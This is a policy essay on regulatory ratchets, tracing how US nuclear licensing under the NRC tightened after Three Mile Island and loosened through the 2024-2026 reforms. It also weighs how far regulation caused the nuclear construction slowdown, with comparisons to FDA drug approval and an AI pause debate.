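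The NRC's standard, "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", sets a stopping point on paper. David Wright, then a commissioner, told an industry meeting in 2023 that once the agency had defined reasonable assurance, it should "Just stop." He also told Adams that the NRC had historically gone beyond its standard, as the aircraft rule illustrates. So a written limit may not hold if officials can still add enhancements.

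However, an open standard is sometimes the right choice. If a safer valve becomes cheap, a regulator should be able to require it even though the old valve was acceptable. Open wording can also help officials loosen requirements. In 2013 the FDA proposed accepting subtle improvements in memory and reasoning as evidence that an Alzheimer's drug worked, where it had previously wanted patients to function better in daily life.

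### When nobody is left to complain

Strict rules may drive away the people who would have argued against them. Adams uses this to explain why the nuclear industry put up little resistance as the NRC added requirements after Three Mile Island. Utilities had no plans to build, so rules for new plants cost them nothing. Suppliers assumed that every competitor would face the same rules. Until the mid to late 1990s, utilities could also usually pass the cost of federal requirements on to customers. Wright, who had regulated utilities before he joined the NRC, said that "when people don't complain regulators take a little more skin from you".

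Several former NRC commissioners and staff members told Adams that more opposition from industry would have served the public better. He does not name them, and he has a financial interest in the industry. But his account explains how a rule could become more secure as it did more damage, which the other mechanisms do not. The firms that might have paid for studies and lawyers move into other work, while rival producers, such as fossil-fuel companies after Chernobyl, keep their lobbyists. Even firms that remain may say little. Miller wrote for the Cato Institute (2016) that drug makers hesitate to complain about delays for fear of antagonising the FDA or alarming their investors.

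Other groups can press a regulator to act in the industry's place. On 11 October 1988, AIDS activists held a protest called Seize Control of the FDA, and two weeks later the agency announced a faster process for HIV drugs. In *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), Carpenter found a wider pattern in which the FDA reviewed drugs faster when the richest organisation for the disease had more money and when the disease received more news coverage. Changes in party control of Congress or the presidency made no apparent difference. In the Harvard Gazette's *Prying the lid off the FDA* (2002), he said that asthma kills more Americans than arthritis, but arthritis drugs got through review sooner because people with arthritis tend to be older, richer and more politically active.

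Differences within the FDA support the same conclusion. The Manhattan Institute found, in data running to 2012, that the agency's cancer and antiviral divisions approved drugs about twice as fast as the average division, without extra resources or any loss of safety. Good management may explain some of the difference, but these divisions also deal with unusually well-organised patients. Fear of blame cannot explain it, because every division works under the same law and could suffer the same scandal.

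The loss of an industry need not be permanent either, because a technology can attract new investors under unfavourable rules if they think the rules will change. By 2021 supporters of new reactor designs were asking Congress to reconsider the NRC's fees. After the 2024 act, the NRC set an hourly rate of $148 for advanced reactor applicants, compared with the full rate of $318.

### Postponement without a decision to ban

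Nick Bostrom describes how a pause could last indefinitely even though nobody wants a permanent ban and no official benefits from delay. He compares it to a swimmer who resolves to go into cold water and then balks at the edge. People often give far more weight to an unpleasant event when it is imminent. Ordinary discounting would explain the swimmer's behaviour only at a rate of around 50% a minute.

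Suppose a government gives full weight to what happens this year and half weight to everything later. In this invented example, lifting a pause creates 6 units of risk in the year it happens and 10 units of benefit afterwards. Lifting it now is worth (½ × 10) − 6 = −1, so the government waits. Lifting it next year is worth ½ × (10 − 6) = +2, so the government sets a date for next year. When that date arrives, the calculation again gives −1, and the government chooses another date, though it may sincerely intend to lift the pause every time.

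Bostrom adds that this can happen even if everyone is consistent. Suppose the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged. Each might do best to wait twenty years for a safer version of the technology. After twenty years they are old and want it soon, but a new group of healthy, middle-aged people has replaced them and also prefers to wait.

He presents this as a theoretical possibility and gives no historical case. He thinks competition would probably prevent it, unless one actor dominates or an international body has broad discretion over timing. If the benefits of lifting a pause come before the harms, the same steep discounting of the future will instead lead a government to lift it too soon.

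### Why agencies differ

An agency's surroundings can strengthen or reverse these tendencies. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. A small group will usually organise when it has a large stake, but a large group with small stakes will not. A safety rule that costs one industry dearly and protects the whole public should therefore face constant pressure to loosen. The aircraft rule faced little such pressure because its costs fell on plants that nobody was yet building. Wilson also argued, in *Bureaucracy* (1989), that agency heads often care more about autonomy than about the size of their budgets, and may even turn down new tasks that would bring controversy.

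In Carpenter's theory of reputation, whether a cautious agency delays or hurries depends on its audience. He says the FDA is slow because it "doesn't want to make visible mistakes", which resembles the argument from unequal blame. But when activists make the victims of delay visible, delay becomes a visible mistake too, and protecting its reputation gives the agency a reason to hurry. Carpenter also found that drugs for diseases that put more people in hospital tended to get faster approval, so officials gave some weight to what patients lost by waiting. An earlier report by the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA often took almost as long over important drugs as over minor ones.

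Miller is less impressed by the reforms. In *Drug Kingpin*, his review of Carpenter's history of the FDA for Issues in Science and Technology, he argues that a regulator who feels uneasy about a new product will still instinctively delay or forbid it. He is puzzled by Carpenter's view that the agency has lost much of its power since a 1997 law. The halving of review times suggests that the agency can change, but it does not show that the remaining delays were justified.

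Presidents can also force changes, as the executive order behind the NRC's current overhaul shows. David Manheim, who favours regulating AI, was not convinced that a policy everyone agreed was irrelevant would stay in place indefinitely, according to *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of a debate over an AI pause. He is probably right about that, but disputes over regulation rarely reach such agreement. Officials who fear blame can usually find some reason to doubt that a rule is unnecessary, and the people who would gain from loosening it may not realise that they would.

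Regulators are therefore most likely to keep outdated rules when they would be blamed for an accident but get little credit for the benefits of loosening the rules, and when nobody with money or votes is pressing for change. The likelihood rises further if established firms are exempt, if the standard requires proof that no risk remains, or if a single body controls the timing and has no rival to embarrass it. In the late 1980s, the FDA also stood to get more blame than credit, but it faced angry patients and changed course within weeks. The NRC had no comparable group pressing it to license new reactors, and Congress did not rewrite its mission until 45 years after Three Mile Island.

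## How American nuclear licensing tightened and later loosened

Congress created the NRC to end a conflict of interest. Since 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had both promoted civilian nuclear power and judged whether reactors were safe, and by the early 1970s critics, including some of its own staff, doubted that one body could do both honestly. Congress abolished the AEC by a law passed in 1974. The NRC opened on 19 January 1975 and took over licensing, while research and promotion went to a new agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

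Reactor rules were already multiplying. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland that the AEC could not leave environmental questions out of its licensing hearings. The AEC responded in 1972 with a list of environmental findings that the official presiding over each hearing had to make. No law required this list. The court had required only that hearings treat environmental questions the same way as safety questions, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026). In 2007 the NRC deleted a similar list from another part of its rulebook as unnecessary, but it kept this one until May 2026, almost 54 years after the AEC introduced it.

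In 1970 the AEC had also begun to publish guides describing the designs and methods its staff would accept. The guides were not legally binding, but an applicant who departed from one had to persuade the staff that another method was as good. The series for power reactors had passed number 140 by the end of 1978. Accidents led to more rules. In March 1975, two months after the NRC opened, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to cable insulation. The fire disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling equipment, and in 1980 the NRC issued fire rules that applied to plants already running. The accident at Three Mile Island, often treated as the start of the tightening, sped up a process that was already well under way.

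### The halt of 1979 and the rules that followed

After the accident the NRC briefly stopped issuing operating licences while it worked out what had gone wrong. In February 1980, eleven months after the accident, the agency let the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee load fuel and test its first reactor at low power. In August it gave a full-power licence to the second reactor at North Anna in Virginia.

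By then a licence was harder to get. The NRC had set out new requirements in an action plan, many of which addressed specific failures at Three Mile Island. Plants had to install an instrument that showed whether the relief valve was actually open, and others that would warn operators when the core was losing its cooling. Every shift needed an adviser with engineering training. Some requirements went well beyond the causes of the accident. From 1980 a plant needed emergency plans covering everyone within about ten miles before it could run at full power, and those plans normally depended on help from state and local governments.

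Utilities with half-built plants had to meet the new demands too. A backfit is a change that a regulator requires in a plant it has already approved, whether the plant is running or still under construction. Backfits were likely because the regulator issued construction permits on the basis of only a preliminary design. Builders often poured concrete before the drawings were finished, and a new requirement could force them to tear out completed work. A 1970 AEC rule limited backfits to changes that brought substantial extra protection, but the agency's staff, and later the NRC's, rarely applied it. They could ask for a change by letter, and a utility waiting for an operating licence had little reason to refuse.

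The emergency planning rule held up the Shoreham plant on Long Island, which was otherwise ready to run. Suffolk County decided in 1983 that no evacuation could work and refused to take part in planning one. The NRC amended its rule in 1987 so that it could accept a utility's own plan where local governments would not cooperate, and in April 1989 it gave Shoreham a full-power licence. By then the utility had agreed to hand the plant over to New York State for dismantling, and Shoreham never went into commercial service.

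### Construction approvals stopped, but operating licences did not

The NRC approved no new power reactor for construction from the end of 1978 until 2012. Popular accounts often say that the United States stopped licensing reactors after Three Mile Island, but the gap was in construction approvals, and it began four months before the accident. The last of the old permits went in November 1978 to the Tennessee Valley Authority's Yellow Creek plant in Mississippi, which the Authority later abandoned. The few utilities with applications still pending withdrew them rather than being refused. In December 1982 the agency even licensed a company to manufacture floating nuclear power plants, but no utility bought one.

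The NRC continued to grant operating licences throughout the 1980s. In the nine years after August 1980 it gave full-power licences to more than 40 reactors, most of which had received their construction permits in the 1970s. American reactors generated about 255 terawatt-hours of electricity in 1979 and about 577 in 1990. The 1990 figure was also more than double the output in 1978, the best year before the accident.

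Nuclear output was therefore still growing in 1990, although no utility had started a new project for more than a decade. The same delay could hide the effect of any licensing regime on an industry whose projects take ten years. AI companies replace their models within months, so a stop on new approvals would show up much sooner.

### Relief for plants that already existed

The NRC also began loosening its rules within seven years of the accident. In 1985 it rewrote the backfit rule. Unless a plant needed a change to reach adequate protection or comply with an existing rule, the staff could now require it only if it would substantially increase protection and the increase justified the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter reactor safety, sued, and a court struck the rule down in 1987 because its wording might have let the agency weigh costs when deciding what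 adequate protection required. The NRC issued a corrected version in 1988, and the court upheld it the following year. Since then the agency has had a written test that a proposed backfit can fail, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its rules can only tighten.

Licence renewal mattered even more to owners. Operating licences ran for 40 years, and in 1991 the NRC adopted a procedure for extending them by 20, which it simplified in 1995. In March 2000, Calvert Cliffs became the first plant to get an extension. Most other reactors followed, and some now have permission to run for 80 years.

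Also in 2000, the agency changed how it inspected plants. Engineers had learned to estimate how likely each combination of failures was to damage a reactor core, and inspectors began to focus more on the equipment that mattered most in those estimates. The agency called this risk-informed oversight. Better methods and better plant performance made the change possible, but the agency was also under pressure. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee that wrote the NRC's budget, had threatened to cut that budget deeply unless the agency changed. Utilities had begun to complain too, because growing competition in the electricity market made it harder to pass costs on.

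A 1989 reform also helped would-be builders by letting a utility apply for a combined licence, which gives permission to build a reactor and, subject to final checks, to run it. This removed the risk that a utility would finish a plant and then fail to get an operating licence. But no company applied for a combined licence until 2007. The NRC approved the first ones in February 2012, for two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia. It eventually approved 14 reactors in all this way, but utilities completed only the two at Vogtle.

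The NRC also added requirements during the same years. It tightened security after the attacks of September 2001, and after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan it ordered plants to keep portable pumps and generators for emergencies. In 2019, though, the commissioners voted three to two to drop some of the further requirements their staff had proposed. Most of the relief that anyone used went to owners of running plants, who had money at stake every day and could take their complaints to Congress.

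### Orders from Congress and the president

The larger changes came from outside the agency. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules that suit any kind of reactor. In June 2024 the Senate passed the ADVANCE Act by 88 votes to 2, and the president signed it in July. The act rewrote the NRC's mission, cut fees for advanced designs, and required the agency to license reactors faster.

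President Trump went much further on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300. It set a target of raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050 and ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. It also required the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months, where approvals had previously taken several years. The revision was also due within 18 months, by November 2026, but the NRC missed that deadline. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, had said in September that the overhaul would run "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

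Demand for electricity explains much of the urgency. American consumption had barely grown from the mid-2000s to about 2020, so the country lost little in any one year by not building reactors. Then technology companies began to plan AI data centres that would each need as much power as a city. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019, if its owner restarted it. McDermott (2026), reporting for the Associated Press in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, links the administration's nuclear plans to this new demand. In its proposed rule of July 2026, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives international competition in AI as one reason it must act urgently.

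AI was one of several causes. Supporters of the ADVANCE Act also wanted carbon-free electricity and worried that Russia and China were winning reactor sales abroad. Congress had been pressing the agency since before the data centre boom began.

### What the NRC has finished so far

The agency began with its own procedures. In November 2025 it rescinded several rules of practice it considered redundant or inconsistent with statutes, the law firm Morgan Lewis reports in *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025). The following spring it removed the list of hearing findings from 1972.

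A separate order required the NRC to put expiry dates on some of its regulations. The affected rules will lapse on 8 January 2027 unless the agency extends them, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* (2026). The NRC had meant to include the 2009 aircraft impact rule. It added the dates through a direct final rule, which takes effect without further drafting unless someone submits a significant objection. According to its Federal Register notice (2026), the agency received eleven comments, found some of those about aircraft significant, and withdrew that part. A few comments were therefore enough to preserve the aircraft rule for now, despite the president's demand for repeal. The order also exempts regulations that a statute requires and those that belong to a permitting regime, so most of the NRC's licensing rules have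 no expiry date.

On 22 October 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finalised a rule that Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026) describes as the first major change to the agency's reactor regulations under Executive Order 14300. A company with a novel design must show that its safety features work, through some mix of analysis, tests, prototypes and experience. It may now rely on a demonstration reactor that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already authorised. The executive order had asked the NRC to look only at risks those departments had not already addressed, but under the final text in the NRC's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, applicants must still meet every NRC requirement and account for any change in design, site or hazards. The NRC had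 proposed the rule less than seven months earlier, on 2 April, and received 136 comments.

Eight days later, the NRC issued a rule on contested hearings, in which opponents can challenge a licence. These hearings often took years. The NRC now aims to complete most of them in about a year and the simplest in six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Much of the time saved should come from starting a hearing as soon as the agency accepts an objection for argument, instead of waiting for its staff to finish their technical review. The rule does not change the standards for a licence.

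In November the NRC moved to narrow the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that has reviewed reactor safety since the 1950s. A direct final rule would limit the committee mostly to reviews that Congress requires and to "truly novel or noteworthy" safety questions. The committee would no longer automatically review licence renewals, and it would need the commissioners' approval before starting a general study of its own. Its chairman, Greg Halnon, endorsed the change in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). According to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026), the rule is due to take effect on 1 February 2027, but a significant adverse comment before 17 December would send it through the ordinary rulemaking procedure.

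In *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, the investment writer Gayed (2026) calls the committee a bottleneck for 85 coming renewals. The NRC estimates he quotes suggest a minor one. Each renewal would take 87.5 fewer hours of review and $23,000 less in travel. At the agency's standard rate of $337 an hour, the review time is worth about $29,500, which is trivial for a plant that sells hundreds of millions of dollars of electricity a year. Months of delay could cost more, but a running reactor can normally keep operating while the NRC considers a renewal if its owner applied early enough. Gayed also notes that the NRC has received no applications under the new rules that Congress ordered in 2019 to cover all reactor types.

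The broadest changes are still proposals. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal, published in July 2026, to overhaul licensing. It would affect nearly every stage of a reactor's life, from early site work to emergency planning, and would let the agency renew licences for 40 years at a time instead of the current 20. Nieh says this opens a path to running reactors for a century.

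### ALARA, LNT and the charge of a ratchet

The other July proposal concerns the two ideas that critics of nuclear regulation attack most often. LNT, the linear no-threshold model, assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose and that no dose is completely safe:

extra risk = β × dose

The NRC's figures imply that β is about 5 fatal cancers per 10,000 people for each rem. Someone who received 10 millirem a year for 70 years would accumulate 0.7 rem and have about a 0.04% extra risk of dying of cancer.

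ALARA requires operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limits. It follows naturally from LNT. If risk is proportional to dose, removing one millirem does the same good whether the worker started with 5,000 millirem or with 5. Further reductions therefore always have some benefit, and the only limit on them is what counts as "reasonably" achievable.

Critics argue that a standard of reasonableness cannot limit how much protection regulators demand. In *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020), the engineer Jack Devanney contends that regulators judge what is reasonable by what the industry can afford. If a company finds a cheaper way to build reactors, regulators can then consider more protection reasonable, and its cost cancels the saving. If one plant achieves very low radiation doses, inspectors may also expect others to match it. Critics call this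 a ratchet because neither process works in reverse.

The NRC put a number on "reasonably" in 1975, when it told designers to add equipment for cleaning a plant's routine releases if the equipment cost less than $1,000 for each person-rem it spared the people living within 50 miles. A filter costing $50,000 a year would be required if it spared them 100 person-rem a year, at $500 per person-rem, but not if it spared them only 10, at $5,000 per person-rem. With β at 5 in 10,000, the threshold amounts to $2 million for each death avoided. The agency has since raised the figure it uses in other cost-benefit studies to more than $5,000, partly because the government now puts a higher value on a life. The threshold limited what ALARA could require, but it did not apply to everything ALARA covered. Inside the plant, much was left to judgement, and in 1991 the NRC made ALARA programmes compulsory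 for everyone it licensed.

In 2015 several petitioners asked the NRC to abandon LNT and ALARA, partly because of the cost. The agency refused, saying that ALARA required only reasonable measures, not the lowest achievable dose. *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), in the American Nuclear Society's magazine *Nuclear News*, reports that the NRC still interprets the rule this way. But the agency now argues that people have read ALARA as a demand to keep cutting doses "without a reasonable stopping point", and that inconsistent enforcement justifies removing it.

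The executive order called LNT flawed, but the NRC did not find that low doses are harmless. It concluded that no alternative model had enough support to use in regulation, and it would keep LNT as the basis of its dose limits. Two large, continuing studies of radiation workers have so far found that some cancers increase roughly in line with dose, even at low doses. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, complains that the proposal does not acknowledge key studies of this kind, but he otherwise finds it broadly consistent with current science.

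In place of ALARA, the agency would require particular precautions at particular doses. Its examples include training for workers who expect to receive 100 millirem a year and individual dose monitoring at 500. Nieh says that the limits do not change, which is true of the main ones, 5 rem a year for workers and 100 millirem for members of the public. But a worker could receive up to twice the annual limit in one year without the exemption now required, as long as the five-year average stayed below the limit. The level of routine releases at which a plant must consider corrective action would rise from 10 to 25 millirem a year. The NRC calculates that a person exposed to 25 millirem a year for 70 years would have a 0.09% extra risk of fatal cancer, compared with 0.04% at 10 millirem.

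Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University, supports the move to graded precautions but thinks workers should get individual monitors at 100 millirem. She also objects that the agency would relax the annual limit without tracking anyone's lifetime dose.

ALARA seems to cost running plants very little, although critics blame it for crippling the industry. The NRC expects its removal to save the industry $9.53 million a year, or about $100,000 per reactor if all of that went to the country's roughly 95 power reactors. Bahadori points out that workers might demand higher pay if their doses rose. The estimate has limits, since existing plants have already paid for their shielding and may keep their current programmes. Nieh expects designers of new reactors to benefit more. According to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026), he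 told reporters that these designers were "trying to hit a moving target" when deciding how much shielding would satisfy the agency. But most of the demands that followed Three Mile Island would have existed without ALARA, because they concerned valves, cables, training and emergency plans rather than radiation doses.

The NRC took comments on the proposal until 31 August and expected to issue a final rule within months. The Department of Energy has already stopped using ALARA at its own sites.

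### The dispute over safety and independence

The NRC and the industry argue that the agency can remove work that adds no safety without lowering the standard a reactor must meet. Several of the changes fit that description. The hearing findings of 1972 do not seem to have protected anyone, and holding a hearing at the same time as a technical review weakens neither. Nieh also says the agency will miss its 18-month target whenever a safety question needs longer.

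Edwin Lyman, the physicist who leads nuclear safety work at the Union of Concerned Scientists, rejects this account. He objected in 2024 that the new mission the ADVANCE Act gave the NRC would push it towards the minimum level of regulation at every site it oversees. When Trump signed Executive Order 14300, Lyman warned that it would destroy the agency's independence and all but guarantee a serious accident or release of radiation.

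Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who opposes a general licence for AI, wrote *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) with Sofia Guerra for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. They argue that governments and companies are using a supposed AI arms race to justify weakening nuclear safeguards that took decades to develop, including LNT and ALARA, and to put pressure on the regulator's judgement.

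The critics have good evidence that the NRC has become less independent. President Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, and the NRC must now submit its important rules to the White House before issuing them. Murphy reports that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security think tank, concluded in September 2026 that Trump's orders had compromised the agency's political independence. Nieh replied that the NRC makes its own decisions and follows general policy as other agencies do. But Trump went well beyond general policy in Executive Order 14300. He told the NRC which scientific model to reconsider, called that model flawed in advance, and set deadlines for the results.

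Under the October rule on demonstration reactors, the Department of Energy's judgement that a design is safe can now count towards a commercial licence. This revives an older worry about mixing promotion with regulation, because the department inherited the AEC's task of promoting nuclear power and Congress separated the two roles in 1974. The NRC still makes the final decision, so the roles remain separate in law. Whether they remain separate in practice will depend largely on how closely NRC staff examine the department's work when they have 18 months to finish.

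Nobody can yet test Lyman's prediction of an accident. The new rules are months old at most, and no commercial reactor has run under a licence that relied on them. Serious accidents are also so rare that even ten years without one would not disprove his prediction.

### Why the rules moved when they did

The NRC had most of the relevant evidence long before it acted. The petitioners of 2015 made several of the arguments about ALARA that the agency accepted in 2026, and the low-dose studies published in between did not support them. But the losses from not building reactors had grown, and more powerful people felt them. When those losses rise, the warranted restriction R*(D) loosens even if the danger D is unchanged. A government that wants more electricity has a legitimate reason to revisit its reactor rules. But this kind of pressure doesn't show which rules are excessive, and it can push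 R below R*(D) as easily as down to it. The same executive order led the agency to speed up its hearings and to curb a committee of independent safety experts.

The speed of the change also casts some doubt on the theory that procedure keeps old rules alive. The NRC needed 17 months from the executive order to issue its first major reactor rule, and it could presumably have moved about as fast in 1995 or 2010 if Congress or a president had insisted. Owners of running plants won relief from backfits within seven years of Three Mile Island and longer licences within 21 years, because they were already in the industry and could ask for these changes. Companies that might have built new reactors waited for relief until wealthy technology firms wanted to buy the power.

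## How much of the nuclear slowdown regulation caused

Critics who blame the NRC for the slowdown claim that the United States would have kept building reactors if the rules had not tightened after 1979. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Ted Nordhaus writes that costs soared after Three Mile Island at the plants then under construction, and that as a result "the United States stopped building nuclear plants."

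The claim that regulation caused the nuclear slowdown covers three developments. Utilities stopped ordering reactors in the mid-1970s, the reactors they had already begun then became far more expensive, and for decades afterwards utilities built other kinds of plants when they needed new capacity. Regulation could have caused any one of these without causing the others.

### Why utilities stopped ordering reactors

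Reactor orders collapsed four years before the Three Mile Island accident. The yearly counts come from *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a study by the Energy Information Administration, the Department of Energy's statistical office.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
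| 1978 | 2 | 14 |
| 1979 | 0 | 8 |
| 1980 | 0 | 16 |
| 1981 | 0 | 6 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |

By the end of 1982, utilities had cancelled 100 of the 251 reactors they had ever ordered. Of those cancellations, 52 came before 1979, the year of the accident at Three Mile Island. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found in *Three Mile Island* that 40% of all American cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. That share is lower than 52% mainly because utilities kept cancelling reactors after 1982.

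Nuclear construction slowed mainly because American demand for electricity began growing more slowly. Consumption grew by about 7% a year from 1960 until the early 1970s, but by about 3% a year after the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, according to *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011). A reactor might take ten years to plan and build. In that time, demand nearly doubles at 7% a year but rises by only 34% at 3%, so a utility needs about a third as much new capacity. Utilities normally aim to have 15–20% more capacity than peak demand. The national surplus reached 27% in 1974 and stayed between 30% and 41% from 1975 to 1984. Utilities reacted quickly, postponing 70 reactors by the end of September 1974, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

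Utilities were also short of money. Privately owned utilities raised 30% of their construction funds from outside investors in 1965, and by 1980 they needed 53%. Their share prices had fallen below the book value of their assets, so each sale of new shares diluted the existing owners' stake. Koomey and Hultman also point to interest rates, which peaked near 20% around 1980. That was five years after orders collapsed, so the peak explains the trouble at half-built plants better than it explains the lack of new ones.

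Coal was the main alternative. In 1982 the Energy Information Administration expected reactors entering service in 1995 to have a significant cost advantage over coal plants only in New England and the South Atlantic states.

The 1983 study collected the utilities' reasons for all 100 cancellations, and most utilities gave more than one. They cited lower demand forecasts for 52 cancellations, financial constraints for 44, changing or uncertain regulation for 38, and a lost cost advantage for 18. The Energy Information Administration judged that regulation alone could not justify cancelling a plant, but that it could raise costs and lengthen schedules until a coal plant looked better. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980) also listed demand first, ahead of finance and a slow regulatory system. Utility managers had an incentive to blame regulators rather than their own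 bad forecasts, which makes it more credible that demand mattered most.

Even the Tennessee Valley Authority, which is publicly owned and had no trouble raising capital, could not justify finishing at least four of its reactors, because its forecasts had put the need for them too far in the future.

However, slow demand should have hurt every kind of power station, and nuclear plants fared much worse than the rest. Between 1972 and 1982 utilities cancelled 39 units that would have burned coal, oil or gas, with a total capacity of about 23,000 megawatts. The 100 reactors they cancelled would have had a capacity of almost 110,000 megawatts. Regulation contributed to all three of the reasons the Energy Information Administration gives for the difference, which are that reactors took longer to build, cost more at the start and had less predictable final costs.

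Regulation began contributing to the slowdown well before 1979. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke 2026), citing the work of the analyst Charles Komanoff, reports that the regulator's design guides grew from 21 in 1971 to more than 140 by the end of 1978. Utilities cited regulation about as often for cancellations before the Three Mile Island accident as for those after it. Hultman and Koomey's 40% figure therefore rules out the accident as a cause of the early cancellations, but it does not rule out regulation.

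Defenders of the claim can also reply that cancellations became more serious after the accident. Until 1979 utilities cancelled only reactors they had not started building. They abandoned 18 reactors during construction, all between 1980 and 1982, when the new rules were arriving. But interest rates peaked in the same years and demand forecasts were still falling, so the timing alone cannot show which cause mattered most. Whatever the cause, the Energy Information Administration thought that many of the cancelled reactors would have been worth finishing, because they would have replaced expensive oil and gas.

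### What made plants under construction so expensive

The best-known evidence on costs comes from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. It uses the overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if built at once, without interest during construction. Pielke reports from its results that American reactors under construction in March 1979 and finished later had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. Since overnight cost excludes interest, Pielke attributes the higher cost to redesign and physical rework.

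Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, agree that the accident raised costs through new regulatory requirements. They object to overnight costs because delay is expensive when a builder has borrowed billions. Suppose a builder spends money evenly over T years and pays interest at a continuous rate r. If K is the overnight cost, the total cost at completion is

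K × (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

In an invented example with 10% interest, a plant that takes five years to build costs 1.30 times its overnight cost, and one that takes eleven years costs 1.82 times. If the overnight cost also rises to 2.8 times its original level, the slower plant costs about 3.9 times as much as the faster one. Regulation and interest rates multiply each other's effects here. A rule that delays a plant adds far more to its cost when interest rates are high, so an analyst cannot simply add up a share for each cause.

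Overnight costs still capture most of the rise in construction costs. The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) reports that the full cost rose from about $700 per kilowatt for plants begun in 1966–67 to about $3,100 for those begun in 1974–75, in 1982 dollars. About three quarters of the rise came from using more labour, materials, equipment and land.

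A more serious weakness of the 2.8 figure is that costs were already climbing steeply before the accident. The Cato Institute's *Would carbon tax rejuvenate nuclear energy* notes that overnight costs rose by 190% among the 48 reactors that utilities began from 1967 onwards and finished before Three Mile Island. In the 1986 study, plants begun in 1968–69 cost $439 more per kilowatt than those begun two years earlier, and the typical 1968–69 plant was finished before the accident. Over the next three two-year periods, the overnight cost per kilowatt rose by $345, $484 and $455. These steady increases look more like a trend that continued through the accident than a jump it caused, although the trend might have levelled off without the accident.

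The agency's researchers tried to separate the causes statistically. With other factors held constant, overnight cost rose about 9% for each year later that construction began. They attributed this to the combined effect of the rules in force at the start and the industry's experience, which should have lowered costs. At that rate, costs double in eight years, but actual overnight costs nearly quadrupled. Much of the remaining increase was associated with longer construction times, which reflected both new rules and poor management, and the researchers could not separate the two. The 9% is not purely regulatory either, because the start date also captures anything else that changed steadily over those years.

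### Where the extra money went

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, approached the problem through accounts instead of dates. They used a Department of Energy database that priced a standard Westinghouse plant between 1976 and 1987, divided into 61 cost accounts. They calculated each account's share of the increase as

(cᵢ in 1987 − cᵢ in 1976) / (total cost in 1987 − total cost in 1976)

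where cᵢ is the cost of account i. Indirect costs made up 72% of the increase. These include engineers' offices, supervisors on the site, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, but not the reactor, the concrete or the workers who installed them.

The 72% is not regulation's share of the increase. Pielke attributes more of it to regulation than Eash-Gates and colleagues do, and he has some support from the database's compilers, who attributed most of the increase to "accountability type requirements", including regulatory reviews and equipment testing. But that category also covers project control and design review, which any owner of a complicated plant would want. The compilers also mentioned low morale and rework caused by inadequate planning.

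To get closer to regulation's share, Eash-Gates and colleagues took one structure, the containment building, which is the airtight steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They modelled its direct cost per watt as a sum over the materials:

Σ (Vᵢ / Q) × (fᵢpᵢ + wᵢ/vᵢ)

Here Q is the plant's electrical output, Vᵢ is the volume of each structure, fᵢpᵢ is the cost of material per unit of volume, wᵢ is the hourly wage, and vᵢ is the volume that one worker installs in an hour. Labour cost therefore rises as productivity falls. Between 1976 and 1987 the installation rate for concrete fell by half, which doubled the labour cost of each cubic metre. The rate for steel fell by 40%, which raised its labour cost by two thirds.

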